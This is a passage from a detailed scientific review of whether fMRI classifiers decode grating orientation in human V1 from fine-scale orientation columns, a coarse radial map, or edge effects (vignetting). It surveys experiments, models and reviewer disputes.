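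Kamitani and Sawahata argued that the rising correlations alone do not show how easily a classifier can separate responses to different gratings, because smoothing can make those responses more alike too. They then repeated Op de Beeck's simulation with a small random head movement on each trial and the usual software correction for it. Because that correction already mixes neighbouring voxels, correlations rose with smoothing even when the simulated cells had only a fine-scale arrangement. Op de Beeck's results were therefore consistent with either a coarse or a fine-scale source.

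However, the proof concerns an ideal classifier, and real classifiers must learn their weights from limited data. Misaki, Luh and Bandettini (2013), in *The effect of spatial smoothing on fMRI decoding of columnar-level organization*, examined the linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Smoothing compresses the data along some directions more than others, and a compressed direction adds little to the gap. In a row of 3 mm voxels smoothed with a Gaussian kernel 6 mm wide at half its height, a pattern that alternates from each voxel to the next keeps only about 6% of its amplitude, while a pattern that repeats every 24 mm keeps 80%. To use both equally well, the classifier would need to give the fine pattern about 14 times as much weight, but its training penalises large weights.

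Misaki and colleagues tested this on real scans by decoding which eye received a stimulus. Heavy smoothing lowered accuracy on average, although the effect varied between participants. If support vector machines do lose sensitivity to fine patterns in this way, Op de Beeck's finding becomes somewhat more convincing again, because it came from a support vector machine. The loss of accuracy in the eye experiment indicates that differences between nearby voxels carried information, but even those differences are much coarser than columns.

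### A map of radial preferences

The case for a coarse source became much stronger in 2011, when Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues proposed in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns* that the orientation information comes from a particular map, formed by the radial bias. A voxel that responds to the area directly above the centre of gaze tends to prefer vertical stripes, and one that responds to the area directly to the right tends to prefer horizontal stripes. The preferred orientation turns steadily between these two positions, and because V1 is a map of the visual field, it also changes smoothly across the cortex.

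Earlier studies had found a radial bias in humans and macaques. The bias may begin in the eye, where nerve cells outside the centre of the retina tend to have branches that stretch towards it. Recordings in cats and macaques have also revealed radial preferences in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1.

Freeman and colleagues measured the map with a phase-encoded design, in which the stimulus changes in a steady cycle and the timing of a voxel's response indicates its preference. A grating filled a ring between 4.5° and 9.5° from the centre of gaze and stepped through 16 orientations, 1.5 seconds each, repeating the cycle every 24 seconds. They fitted a sine wave with a 24-second period to each voxel's response. Once the delay of the blood response is removed, a wave that peaks 6 seconds into the cycle indicates a preference for an orientation 45° on from the first.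 To cancel the delay, they ran half the scans with the grating turning the other way, reversed those recordings in time and averaged the two sets. During the scans, the volunteers watched a stream of digits at the centre of the screen and reported repeats, which kept their attention and eyes away from the grating.

In a separate session, a pair of flickering checkerboard wedges on opposite sides of the centre replaced the grating. The wedges rotated on the same 24-second schedule, so the timing of each voxel's response gave its angular position, which is its direction from the centre of gaze. If every voxel had a perfect radial preference, its response timings for the grating and the wedges would match.

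The match was fairly close. Across three people scanned at 3 tesla with 2 mm voxels, preferred orientation and angular position had a circular correlation of 0.52, a measure that treats 179° and 1° as almost the same orientation. The correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 in individuals and reached 0.78 in the half of the voxels with the clearest responses. The two maps were aligned to within 9° in each person. Responses to the turning grating were a fifth as strong as responses to the wedges, which may be why earlier researchers could decode orientation without noticing a map.

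Freeman and colleagues also tested how well a voxel's angular position in the visual field predicts its response to orientation. They fitted a sine wave to half of the grating scans and compared it with the other half. The typical correlation was 0.31 when the wave's timing came from the voxel's own response to gratings and 0.33 when it came from the wedges. Angular position therefore predicted the response to orientation about as well as a direct measurement did. The comparison somewhat favours the wedges, because their stronger signal gives a less noisy estimate of timing.

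The map also appeared with a grating whose edges faded out over 5° and with finer, sharper stripes like those Kamitani and Tong used, although the correlations with angular position fell to 0.36 and 0.28 respectively. Freeman and colleagues found no clear map near the centre of gaze, but they leave open whether one exists there, because even ordinary retinotopic maps are hard to measure in that part of V1.

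One volunteer returned for a second session, and the orientation preferences from the two sessions correlated at 0.69. Freeman and colleagues take this stability as evidence for the map. Voxels never fall in exactly the same place on different days, and a shift of a millimetre would change the mixture of columns in each voxel but hardly affect a map that changes over centimetres. The same reasoning suggests that Kamitani and Tong's classifier, which still worked a month or more later, may have relied on the map too. Columns could explain that result only if their irregularities created biases in regions wide enough to survive the shift.

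### Averaging along the map

Two further tests examined whether a classifier uses the map. In the first, Freeman and colleagues checked whether the map is sufficient for decoding. They sorted voxels into bins by angular position, averaged the voxels in each bin into a "supervoxel", and trained a classifier to identify the 16 orientations from these averages. For comparison, they sorted the same voxels into bins at random.

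With many narrow bins, each bin averaged over little of the signal, and both versions were accurate. As the bins became fewer and wider, accuracy with random bins fell to chance (6.25% for 16 orientations). Accuracy with bins based on angular position stayed well above chance, even with very few bins.

If each voxel's response follows a cosine that peaks at its radial orientation, averaging over a bin 60° wide preserves 83% of the orientation signal, because the voxels in the bin have similar preferences. In a large random bin, the voxels' preferences span all orientations, so their signals nearly cancel. Three 60° bins cover the full 180° range of orientations, and their three cosines, which peak at different orientations, are enough to determine any orientation if the noise is low.

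The test shows that organisation by angular position carries enough information to decode the grating's orientation. It does not show whether the original voxels also carried information from columns, because the averaging would have removed most of it. It also does not show that the signal comes from neurons' orientation tuning, since anything else about the grating that varied with angular position would survive the averaging.

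### Removing the map

The second test was meant to show that the map is necessary. If decoding depends on it, removing the map from the data should remove the ability to decode. For each voxel, let y be its response over time to the turning grating and x a sine wave with the timing measured from the wedges. Freeman and colleagues subtracted the part of y that lies along x:

r = y − ((y·x)/(x·x)) x

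They then trained and tested a classifier on the remainder, r. Accuracy was 54% before the subtraction and 20% after it. When they shuffled the timings among voxels and subtracted those instead, accuracy fell only to 43%.

If voxels got their preferences from a chance mixture of columns, those preferences would be unrelated to angular position. Subtracting the map would then have lowered accuracy to around 43%, about as much as subtracting the shuffled version, a wave with random timing. Accuracy fell much further, which indicates that most of the information in these scans followed the map.

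However, 20% is still three times chance. Freeman and colleagues attributed the remainder to errors in measuring the map. Even a 10° error in a voxel's estimated preferred orientation shifts the sine wave by 20° of its cycle, because a full cycle covers only 180° of orientation. The subtraction then leaves 34% of the voxel's radial signal in place.

To find out how much accuracy such errors could explain, they brought two of the volunteers back for another session with the wedges. They used the first wedge session to subtract the map from the second session's data, then tried to decode the wedges' angular position from what was left. Angular position is easier to decode than orientation, so they first added noise until the two could be decoded with equal accuracy before the subtraction. The 20% for orientation fell within the range this procedure produced for angular position. They concluded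 that the map was necessary and that any other source was negligible.

The result shows only that errors in the subtraction could explain all of the remaining accuracy. Columns could still have made a small contribution that went undetected. The range came from only two people and covered the middle 68% of simulated outcomes.

Kamitani and Tong had reached nearly the opposite conclusion because their own control for radial bias raised the decoding error only slightly. But they removed the average response of each slice of the visual field, whereas Freeman and colleagues removed each voxel's radial preference separately. Suppose one voxel in a slice responds to the radial orientation with a value of 2 and another with 0. Subtracting their average of 1 leaves +1 and −1, and a classifier can still use that difference. Voxels vary widely in how strongly they respond, so a fair amount of radial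 information could have remained after the earlier control.

### A baseline that was too high

Pratte, Sy and colleagues (2016), in *Radial bias is not necessary for orientation decoding*, first repeated the removal test, using the same stimuli and timing at 3 tesla, with 3 mm voxels. They got the same result. After they removed the radial bias, accuracy was 26%, no better than the baseline from the wedges in any of the four participants. They then argued that the baseline was flawed.

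The wedge data exaggerate how much accuracy an imperfect subtraction of the radial bias would leave behind, because of the shape of the responses. A sharp-edged wedge enters and leaves a voxel's part of the visual field suddenly, which produces a narrower peak than a sine wave. Mathematically, a narrow peak that recurs every 24 seconds is the sum of a 24-second sine wave and faster ones, called harmonics, with periods of 12 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. The subtraction removes only the 24-second wave, so the wedge's position can still be decoded fairly easily from the harmonics. The response to a turning grating is close to a pure sine wave and leaves no such residue.

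Pratte and colleagues corrected this in two ways. First, they also subtracted the second and third harmonics from the wedge data, which lowered the baseline. Orientation accuracy was then clearly above the baseline in three of the four participants, with a weaker difference in the fourth. Second, they ran an experiment in which the wedge's contrast faded gradually along its direction of rotation, which weakened the harmonics, and otherwise followed the original procedure. Orientation accuracy was above the baseline in all three participants in this experiment.

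The second correction is more convincing because it does not require deciding which harmonics to remove. Both corrections undermine the claim that the map is necessary, but not the finding that it is sufficient. Subtracting the radial bias still lowered accuracy considerably, so Pratte and colleagues agree that the bias is one source of the information.

### Complex preferences and slow blood responses

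A further difficulty with phase-encoded designs is that orientation and time change together. The slow blood response therefore smooths out differences between neighbouring orientations too. To see which preferences would suffer, write a voxel's response to orientation θ as a sum of waves:

response = a₀ + a₁cos(2θ − φ₁) + a₂cos(4θ − φ₂) + a₃cos(6θ − φ₃)

The first wave has one peak in the 180° range of orientations, the second has two and the third has three. The first wave alone can describe a simple radial bias. When the grating takes 24 seconds to turn through 180°, the waves have periods of 24, 12 and 8 seconds in the scan, and the blood response weakens faster waves more.

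Columns should produce all three waves. If each column has a bell-shaped tuning curve 40° wide at half its height, and a voxel contains a random mixture of columns, the two-peaked wave would typically be about 60% as strong as the single-peaked one, and the three-peaked wave about a quarter as strong. Freeman and colleagues had reasoned that any reliable multi-peaked part of the response would survive their subtraction. Since little accuracy remained afterwards, they concluded that this part must be negligible. But with a fast-turning grating, the blood response might already have weakened it.

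Pratte and colleagues therefore slowed both stimuli to 72 seconds per cycle. The three waves now had periods of 72, 36 and 24 seconds, so even the three-peaked wave was no faster than the original single-peaked wave. They kept the sharp-edged wedge and the original baseline. Accuracy for orientation exceeded the baseline in three of four participants, although overall accuracy was lower, probably because slow signals are harder to separate from slow drifts in scanner noise.

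Finally, they abandoned the steady cycle and showed one orientation at a time in 16-second blocks, in random order. They then compared models of each voxel's response, penalising those with more adjustable parameters. A single peak best described about a third of V1 voxels, and most of the rest needed two or three. In a separate check on data left out of the fitting, adding the two-peaked wave improved the prediction for 95% of voxels, but also adding the three-peaked wave helped in only about half. The model with up to two peaks also gave the most accurate readout when they combined all the voxels.

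These results are strong evidence against a single-peaked radial map as the only source, but weaker evidence for columns. V1 responds somewhat more to horizontal and vertical stripes than to oblique ones, which produces a preference with two peaks, 90° apart, without fine structure. Pratte and colleagues point out that voxels with complex preferences appeared throughout V1, which counts against explanations confined to one part of the visual field, such as a vertical bias near the centre of gaze. A two-peaked preference across all of V1 would be harder to exclude this way. Pratte and colleagues accept that other coarse biases may contribute.

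### Fine patterns and opposite neighbours

Researchers have also filtered voxel patterns by spatial scale to look for a fine-scale contribution. Swisher and colleagues (2010) found that decoding got worse when they kept only the broad variation, but stayed well above chance when they removed the broad variation. They concluded that irregular columns and their blood vessels were involved. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues reported the same pattern of results in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* (2013). They argued that if decoding relied only on a global map, the fine variation would be mostly noise, so accuracy should be highest after filtering it out.

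Freeman and colleagues had already tested this kind of argument on angular position, which no one thinks classifiers decode from orientation columns. Filtering affected the decoding of angular position and orientation in almost the same way. The map of angular position changes direction abruptly at the border between V1 and V2, and the folds of the cortex distort it further. These abrupt changes and distortions add fine variation to the voxel pattern, so information from a coarse map can remain after a filter removes broad variation. The filtering results are therefore poor evidence for columns, though they are not evidence against them.

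Alink, Krugliak and colleagues also noted that the experiments that revealed the map used large gratings, whose stripes form one coherent shape across the visual field. The map might therefore partly reflect the spread of attention over that shape, or signals returning to V1 from areas that process whole forms. Their results suggest that coherent form contributes to the map to some extent, though they still consider it plausible that V1 neurons have radial and vertical preferences of their own.

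In *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017) more directly challenge the idea that the signal's source is exclusively coarse. They examined 2 mm voxels in a small patch of V1 that represents part of one quarter of the visual field. They found voxels with reliably opposite orientation preferences mixed together, and a classifier could read the orientation from either set alone. A smooth radial or vertical map cannot produce this arrangement by itself, because it would give neighbouring voxels in such a patch similar preferences. Uneven mixtures of columns could, and so could veins that drain different columns into neighbouring voxels.

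## The view that the readout tracks a by-product of the stimulus

Under both biased sampling and the radial map, each voxel responds more strongly to some orientations because of the neurons inside it. In 2014 the neuroscientist Thomas Carlson used simulations to argue that a classifier might not need such a preference. In his model, every voxel covered all orientations equally, but the pattern across voxels still changed with the orientation of a ring-shaped grating because of responses at the edge of the ring, where the stripes meet the blank background. The readout would then depend on the border the experimenter chose for the grating.

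Carlson did not explain the effect mathematically, and Clifford and Mannion suggested in 2015 that it was a computing artefact. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) offered an explanation in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* and tested it in people. They call the effect stimulus vignetting because any change of contrast across a grating, even a gradual one, can cause it.

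### How an edge changes a grating

Any image is a sum of endless gratings with different orientations and spatial frequencies, where spatial frequency is the number of stripes per degree of the visual field. An endless grating is a single component of this kind, but if its contrast varies from place to place, other components appear. Let cos(2πfy) describe horizontal stripes with frequency f, where y is height. If the contrast varies from left to right with frequency u, the image contains the product:

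cos(2πfy) cos(2πux) = ½cos(2π(fy + ux)) + ½cos(2π(fy − ux))

These are two new gratings, tilted to either side of horizontal, with frequency √(f² + u²). If the contrast instead varies from top to bottom, the product is:

cos(2πfy) cos(2πuy) = ½cos(2π(f + u)y) + ½cos(2π(f − u)y)

Both of these gratings are still horizontal, but one is finer than the original and the other is coarser.

An edge combines many such variations in contrast. Suppose f = 1 cycle per degree and u = 0.3. A vertical edge, which cuts across the horizontal stripes, adds gratings tilted by about 17° with a frequency of 1.04. A horizontal edge, which runs along the stripes, adds frequencies of 1.3 and 0.7. V1 neurons respond to a limited range of spatial frequencies. In the model Roth and colleagues used, this range is half an octave, or about 0.84 to 1.19 for neurons that prefer a frequency of 1. Some of these neurons respond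 to the tilted gratings, but none respond much to the finer and coarser ones. The response summed over neurons of every orientation is therefore larger where the edge cuts across the stripes.

In a ring centred on the point of gaze, the edge is horizontal directly above the centre, where vertical stripes cut across it, and vertical directly to the right, where horizontal stripes do. All the way round, stripes that point towards the point of gaze meet the edge at right angles. The ring should therefore produce a radial bias even in voxels with no orientation preference.

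Roth and colleagues confirmed this with a model that filters an image into six orientation channels at each of 15 spatial frequencies. The filters cover all orientations evenly, which guards against the kind of artefact Clifford and Mannion suspected. For each simulated voxel, Roth and colleagues summed the six channels so that no voxel had a built-in orientation preference. When they gave the model the gratings from Freeman and colleagues' experiment, it still produced the radial map.

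Freeman and colleagues also tried a grating with soft edges, but this does not rule out vignetting, because a gradual fade spreads the effect over more of the visual field without removing it.

### Rings and wedges

If vignetting produces the map, changing the frame should change the map. Roth and colleagues multiplied the same gratings by one of two fixed patterns, or modulators. The radial modulator divided the grating into concentric rings, whose edges ran around the centre of gaze. The angular modulator divided it into wedges, whose edges pointed towards the centre. According to the model, the rings should produce a radial bias and the wedges a tangential one, rotated 90° from the first.

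Thirteen people were scanned, five at 3 tesla and eight at 7 tesla. The grating rotated on a 24-second cycle, as in Freeman and colleagues' study, while the modulator stayed the same throughout each scan. Any response that followed the cycle therefore came from the grating's orientation or from its interaction with the modulator. A task at the centre of the screen again kept attention off the grating.

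The voxels' preferred orientations turned by 90° between modulators, as predicted. Roth and colleagues also predicted each voxel's preference by applying the model to its population receptive field, the region of the visual field that drives the voxel. Predicted and measured preferences had small but highly significant circular correlations of 0.26 for the radial modulator and 0.20 for the angular one.

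Roth and colleagues got a clearer result with a classifier. Its accuracy was high when they trained and tested it on the same modulator, but below chance when they trained it on one modulator and tested it on the other. A classifier with no useful information would be at chance, so this one was making systematic errors. It made them because vertical stripes behind wedges produced a pattern like that of horizontal stripes behind rings. When they shifted the orientation labels for one modulator by 90°, accuracy across modulators rose well above chance, to slightly below the accuracy within one modulator.

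Duan and Curtis (2024), in *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts*, used the same kinds of modulator with 16 new participants and three orientations. While people looked at the gratings, a classifier trained on activity in early visual areas for gratings with one modulator could not identify the orientations of gratings with the other.

These results show that vignetting can dominate a readout, but they leave room for a smaller contribution from neurons. Suppose each voxel has a fixed orientation preference of typical strength F, from columns or a neural map, and a vignetting preference of typical strength V, which reverses when the modulator changes. If the two are unrelated across voxels, then without noise the same orientation behind the two modulators produces patterns with a correlation of:

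(F² − V²) / (F² + V²)

If V is twice F, the correlation is −0.6, so a classifier would fail to transfer even though the fixed preference is half as strong as vignetting. Shifting the labels by 90° changes the correlation to +0.6, whereas vignetting alone would give +1. The best evidence about F is therefore the shortfall in accuracy after the shift, compared with what vignetting alone would give. In the experiment, this shortfall was small and only just significant (p = 0.046). Roth and colleagues suggest that it could come from the outer and inner borders of the stimulus, which were the same for both modulators, but they do not rule out another source of orientation information.

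The 90° turn also does not prove that the model has the right mechanism. Many V1 neurons respond less when stripes surround their receptive field, often least when the stripes lie beyond the two ends of the neuron's preferred line. A neuron next to an edge of the frame that cuts across this line escapes much of the suppression. Roth and colleagues note that this could produce a radial bias with a circular frame. By the same reasoning, wedges should turn the bias by 90°. The readout would still depend on the frame, but through neurons tuned to orientation.

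### Smaller voxels

Varying the voxel size is another way to distinguish the effects of columns from those of vignetting. A smaller voxel averages over fewer columns, so any preference from columns should become stronger. Vignetting should hardly change, because neighbouring neurons respond to nearly the same part of the edge. At 7 tesla, Roth and colleagues used voxels as small as 0.9 mm and still found the pattern that vignetting predicts, with no sign of columns. They concluded that vignetting is the main source of orientation information for voxels of 1 mm or larger.

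The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voxel size, because the 3-tesla and 7-tesla scans used different people and the stripes were almost three times as fine at 7 tesla. Blur from blood vessels also limits what smaller voxels can reveal. Still, the result agrees with Olman's later failure to find reliable columns with 0.6 mm voxels.

### What the reviewers disputed

*eLife* published the paper's reviews and the replies to them. The reviewers, Floris de Lange, Kendrick Kay and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, all praised the experiment but objected to some of the paper's claims. De Lange questioned whether correlations of 0.20 and 0.26 could support calling vignetting "a primary source" of the coarse bias. Kriegeskorte added that a poor model can be highly significant even if it explains only a tiny part of the data. Squaring the correlations suggests the model explained only about 4% to 7% of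 the variation in preferences.

Roth and colleagues removed the disputed sentence. In the published paper, they point out that errors in measuring receptive fields, estimating preferences and aligning scans from different days would all lower the correlations. It is hard to know how much the model failed to explain without an estimate of the highest correlation such noisy data could produce. The classifier's below-chance transfer is stronger evidence because it does not depend on receptive-field estimates.

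Kriegeskorte also argued that the result undercut the 2011 paper by Freeman and colleagues, two of whom, Heeger and Merriam, also worked on the new one. He took the 2011 paper to mean that V1 has more neurons tuned to radial orientations, whereas vignetting could produce the same map without them. Roth and colleagues replied that Freeman and colleagues had already considered edge effects, and that Carlson's account supports the 2011 paper's main conclusion because vignetting is itself a coarse bias. This reply defends the claim about spatial scale, but it leaves the radial map much weaker as evidence of how V1 neurons are tuned.

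Another question was whether a classifier could still work far from any edge. Kriegeskorte pointed out that the ring in Kamitani and Tong's experiment extended from 1.5° to 10° from the centre of gaze. Receptive fields are small near the centre, so vignetting might not have reached the interior of the ring. Roth and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment could not settle this, and doubted that two apparently simple tests would. One was to use a grating that fills the screen, but the grating still ends at the edge of the screen, and a voxel may respond faintly to places far outside the centre of its receptive field. The other was to select voxels that show no response to the edge, but these voxels may still respond too faintly to detect, and a classifier can combine many faint responses.

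This reply makes the vignetting account hard to refute, since faint responses to a distant edge could explain almost any successful readout. But the account still implies accuracy should generally be higher near edges.

### Accuracy across the ring

Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues, including Carlson himself, had already tested this in *Edge-related activity is not necessary to explain orientation decoding* (2017). They used population receptive fields to work out which part of a large ring-shaped grating each voxel covered, and could decode orientation from voxels all across the ring. Accuracy was highest near the inner edge, but there was no second peak at the outer edge, where the edge account predicts one. The voxels with the largest classifier weights were scattered almost at random, with a modest bias towards the centre of gaze. They concluded that edge-related activity is probably not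 necessary for decoding.

The missing peak is a difficulty for a simple edge account. However, receptive fields get larger further from the centre of gaze, so the effect of the outer edge may spread over a wide band instead of forming a distinct peak. The weights are weaker evidence, because a classifier can give a large weight to a voxel that mainly helps cancel noise in other voxels. Roth and colleagues say their results contradict those of Wardle and colleagues, but the two experiments address different claims. Showing that vignetting dominates with rings and wedges does not show that a classifier needs it with an ordinary grating.

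Evidence from magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, also suggests that edges are not the whole explanation. Cichy (2015) reports five experiments with this method. The signals contained information about orientation roughly 50 milliseconds after a grating appeared, even with controls for interactions with the stimulus edge. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse scale orientation* (2022) also reports orientation tuning in fMRI that remains after compensating for vignetting.

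Vignetting offers another explanation for the neighbouring voxels with opposite preferences that Alink, Walther and colleagues found in 2017. Their stimuli had additional edges that pointed towards the centre of gaze. Roth and colleagues argue that these edges should produce tangential preferences in some voxels, while the circular borders produce radial preferences in others. Kriegeskorte, a co-author of the 2017 study, agreed that the extra edges complicate its interpretation and suggested a simulation to measure their effect. Until someone does this, the opposite preferences are less secure evidence for columns than they first appeared.

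### The mouse superior colliculus

Vignetting can also affect recordings much finer than fMRI. In *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recorded from the mouse superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives input from the eyes. They used calcium imaging, in which a camera detects a fluorescent signal linked to neural firing. In 363 neurons from six mice, adding an edge to a grating strengthened the responses and the orientation selectivity of neurons whose receptive fields lay on the edge. They connected the effect with saliency, the tendency of some parts of a scene to stand out.

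Kuo, Gardner and Merriam (2025), in *Orientation Maps in Mouse Superior Colliculus Explained by Population Model*, asked whether neurons with no orientation preference could produce these results. Each unit in their model had a circular centre and a wider surround that opposed the centre's response. Like the neurons in the mice, the units responded most to stripes that met the edge of the grating at right angles and showed no consistent preference near its middle. When the frame was changed to a larger circle or a square, the map changed in much the same way in the model as in the mice, but the match was poorer for a diamond.

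With very fine stripes, both the mouse neurons and the model units switched to preferring stripes parallel to the edge. The formulas for the edge components explain why. The model units preferred 0.08 cycles per degree, and the finest grating had a frequency f of 0.32. An edge that cuts across the stripes adds components with frequency √(f² + u²), which cannot be lower than 0.32. An edge parallel to the stripes adds some components with frequency f − u, which can be much closer to 0.08, so the units respond more strongly there. At 0.16 cycles per degree, the switch was complete in the model but partial and messy in the mice. Kuo and colleagues chose the model's settings by eye to match the mouse maps, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

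The original recordings also included 53 individual neurons tested with a horizontal edge, a vertical edge and no edge. Most changed their preferred orientation when the edge changed, as the circular units do. A smaller group kept the same preference, and Kuo and colleagues could reproduce this behaviour only with elongated receptive fields like those in V1. Some neurons in the mouse colliculus may therefore be tuned to orientation.

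Kuo and colleagues also simulated a population of neurons with elongated receptive fields, each with a random preferred orientation. The frame had little effect on individual neurons, but averages over neighbouring neurons showed the same edge-driven map as the circular units. Away from the edge, the averages had weak, patchy preferences, because no neighbourhood had an equal mix of preferred orientations. The simulation produced both vignetting and biased sampling. In an earlier version of the study, *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity*, Kuo and colleagues estimate that a 2.5 mm voxel in human V1 covers about 25 columns, so most of the columns' tuning cancels out and the edge becomes the main source of apparent orientation preference.

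Experimenters have tried to avoid such problems with blurred edges, spirals and other special stimuli. Kuo and colleagues consider the search for a perfect stimulus misguided. Even moving bars can create a false preference if each bar disappears as soon as it touches the edge of the screen, because bars parallel to that edge then stimulate nearby neurons for less time than bars at right angles to it. Kuo and colleagues recommend using models with and without tuned neurons to predict the response to whatever stimulus was used, then comparing both predictions with the data. But their simulations show that this comparison can fail at the population level, since tuned and untuned neurons produced similar maps along the edge. Telling them apart would require the weak preferences inside the frame or recordings from single neurons.

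### Confounds that survive a held-out test

Testing a classifier on held-out data does not protect against vignetting. If the same ring frames every grating, each orientation produces the same edge effect in the training and test data. A classifier that uses only the edge effect can then be as accurate as one that uses columns, and researchers can't tell the two apart by collecting more scans of the same kind. They have to change the edge effect that each orientation produces, as the rings and wedges do, or estimate how much of the result the edge effect could explain.

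A study of the tilt illusion, in which surrounding stripes make a central grating appear tilted, takes the latter approach. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* found that the surround changed how accurately voxel patterns encoded orientation. It then simulated voxel responses to the same images to estimate how much of the change would occur if the neurons' responses stayed the same.

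Eye movements could create a similar problem. If people's eyes drift along a grating's stripes, each orientation produces its own pattern of movement in both the training and the test data. The risk seems to depend on the task. *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions* reports no sign of this confound, whereas *Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation and active viewing* reports it when participants had to attend actively to the gratings.

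Changing a grating's frame can also reveal orientation information that does not depend on the frame. Duan and Curtis asked participants to remember a grating's orientation for 12 seconds after it disappeared. Late in this delay, a classifier trained on gratings with one frame could identify the remembered orientation of gratings with the other, even in V1. When Duan and Curtis mapped the activity back onto the visual field, it formed a line at the remembered angle for both frames. V1 therefore held information about the orientation itself, but in a pattern broad enough for ordinary voxels to detect without any contribution from columns.

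## Which tests can tell a fine source from a coarse one

Columns, a broad map and the edge of a grating can all produce the same decoding accuracy, so a useful test must change something that affects one source more than the others. Researchers have changed the spatial scale of the voxel pattern, the shape of the stimulus and the position of the voxels. Others have tried to image the columns directly, or to decode orientation from the brain's magnetic field instead of signals from its blood.

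Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers use the word "fine". Some call any difference between neighbouring voxels fine-grained, although each voxel covers several columns. A reliable difference between neighbouring voxels is evidence against an explanation that relies only on a map spanning all of V1, but it does not show that a scan can register individual columns.

### Filtering by spatial scale

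Classifiers can still decode orientation after a filter removes the broad variation from a voxel pattern, but the folds and borders of a coarse map could explain this. The filtering studies also estimated how much of the information lies at each scale.

Swisher, Gatenby and colleagues (2010), in *Multiscale pattern analysis of orientation-selective activity in the primary visual cortex*, imaged human V1 with 1 mm voxels and found most of the orientation information at scales of millimetres. Biases extending beyond about 1 cm contributed little.

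For *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, researchers scanned 18 people using 2 mm voxels. Besides filtering the data, they divided the stimulated part of V1, about 44 mm across at its longest, into 36 patches. They could decode orientation after subtracting each patch's average, which left only the differences within patches. They could also decode it from the averages alone, so neither scale held all the information.

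Filtering also cannot distinguish a fine pattern in the brain from a coarse one recorded by unevenly sensitive voxels, as Alink and colleagues explained in 2017. A voxel that lies mostly in grey matter gives a stronger signal than one that also takes in white matter. If the neurons throughout a small region respond 1 unit more to a left-leaning grating than to a right-leaning one, four voxels in a row with sensitivities of 1, 0.4, 1 and 0.4 will record differences of 1, 0.4, 1 and 0.4. Subtracting their average of 0.7 leaves +0.3, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.3. A classifier can use this alternating pattern to tell the gratings apart, even though the whole region has the same preference.

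Uneven sensitivity can shrink a voxel's preference for one grating but should not reverse it. In the example, all four voxels respond more strongly to the left-leaning grating until the filter removes their average. If the region contained a fine-grained pattern, some voxels would respond more strongly to the right-leaning grating in the unfiltered data too, so the direction of each voxel's preference is more informative than the accuracy that remains after filtering.

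### Spirals that balance the radial bias

A logarithmic spiral crosses every line from its centre at the same angle. If one spiral turns clockwise and another anticlockwise, both at 45° to those lines, the two are perpendicular at every point. Both are equally far from the radial direction, so a voxel with a purely radial preference should respond equally to them. A classifier that relied only on the radial map would therefore perform at chance, but one that used orientation columns could still tell the spirals apart.

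Mannion and colleagues used spirals of this kind in *Discrimination of the local orientation structure of spiral Glass patterns* (2009). A Glass pattern consists of pairs of dots, each pair aligned with the local direction of an invisible curve. They could tell the two spirals apart from activity in early visual cortex. Alink and colleagues later did the same with spirals made of continuous stripes.

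But a preference for vertical stripes could also explain the result, even if it were the same throughout V1. Let α be a voxel's direction from the centre of gaze, measured from the horizontal. The two spirals have orientations of α + 45° and α − 45° at that place. If the voxel's response follows a cosine that peaks at vertical (90°), its responses to the two spirals differ by:

cos(2(α + 45° − 90°)) − cos(2(α − 45° − 90°)) = 2 sin(2α)

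The difference is zero directly above, below and beside the centre of gaze, and largest on the diagonals. It is positive in the upper right and lower left quarters of the visual field and negative in the other two. Each quarter therefore has a preferred spiral, and the resulting pattern in V1 is as coarse as the radial map.

Freeman, Heeger and Merriam reported a pattern at this scale in 2013, using scans of three people at a voxel size of 2 mm. They also found that V1's responses to gratings had a radial bias in the outer part of the visual field but a nearly vertical one close to the centre of gaze. They used each voxel's responses to 16 grating orientations and its position in the visual field to predict which spiral it would prefer, and the predictions matched the measured preferences well enough to support a readout. *The basis of orientation decoding in human primary visual cortex*,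 a commentary on this work, says the result suggests that coarse biases are sufficient for decoding.

The match between prediction and measurement is weaker evidence for a coarse source than it seems. A small patch of a spiral looks like a grating, so a voxel with more vertical columns than others would prefer both a vertical grating and whichever spiral was vertical at its location. Freeman and colleagues could still decode the spirals after averaging voxels with similar predicted preferences, but a bias from columns could also survive this averaging because they grouped the voxels by preference, not position. However, they scanned the gratings and the spirals in separate sessions, and the voxels would not have fallen in exactly the same places each time, which would have weakened any contribution from columns. The visible organisation by quarters of the visual field is better evidence for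 a coarse source.

*fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* also tests whether decoding depends on a stimulus's overall form. The researchers cut two gratings into 36 tiles each and swapped every other tile between them. Both new stimuli were patchworks of the two orientations, so they looked alike overall, but they still differed by 90° at every point. A classifier could distinguish them, as well as spirals cut up the same way. Orientation decoding therefore doesn't require stimuli that differ in overall form. It could still rely on a preference for radial orientations, because each tile of a cut-up grating is radial in one stimulus and tangential in the other, at least near the diagonals of the visual field.

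### Neighbouring voxels with opposite preferences

Alink and colleagues found the intermingled voxels with opposite preferences by reanalyzing the data from the same 18 people. They chose four patches of V1, each representing the middle third of one quarter of the visual field. In the patch for the upper right quarter, for example, the right-leaning grating is roughly radial and the left-leaning roughly tangential, so a smooth radial map would make every voxel prefer the right-leaning grating.

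Noise alone would make some voxels appear to have a tangential preference. Alink and colleagues therefore sorted the voxels by preference using only the training data, then tried to decode the gratings from each group in the test data. If noise had produced the tangential preferences, those voxels would show either no preference or a radial one in the test data, and a classifier trained on them would perform at or below chance.

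The decoder identified the grating 63% of the time from the tangential voxels alone, 75% from the radial voxels, and 74% from all of them, where chance was 50%. For spirals, its accuracy was 56% from voxels that preferred horizontal stripes and 68% from those that preferred vertical ones.

The researchers also measured how well the preferences repeated. If t lists the preferences of one group of voxels in the training data and u lists those of the same voxels in the test data, the index is:

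(t·u) / (|t| |u|)

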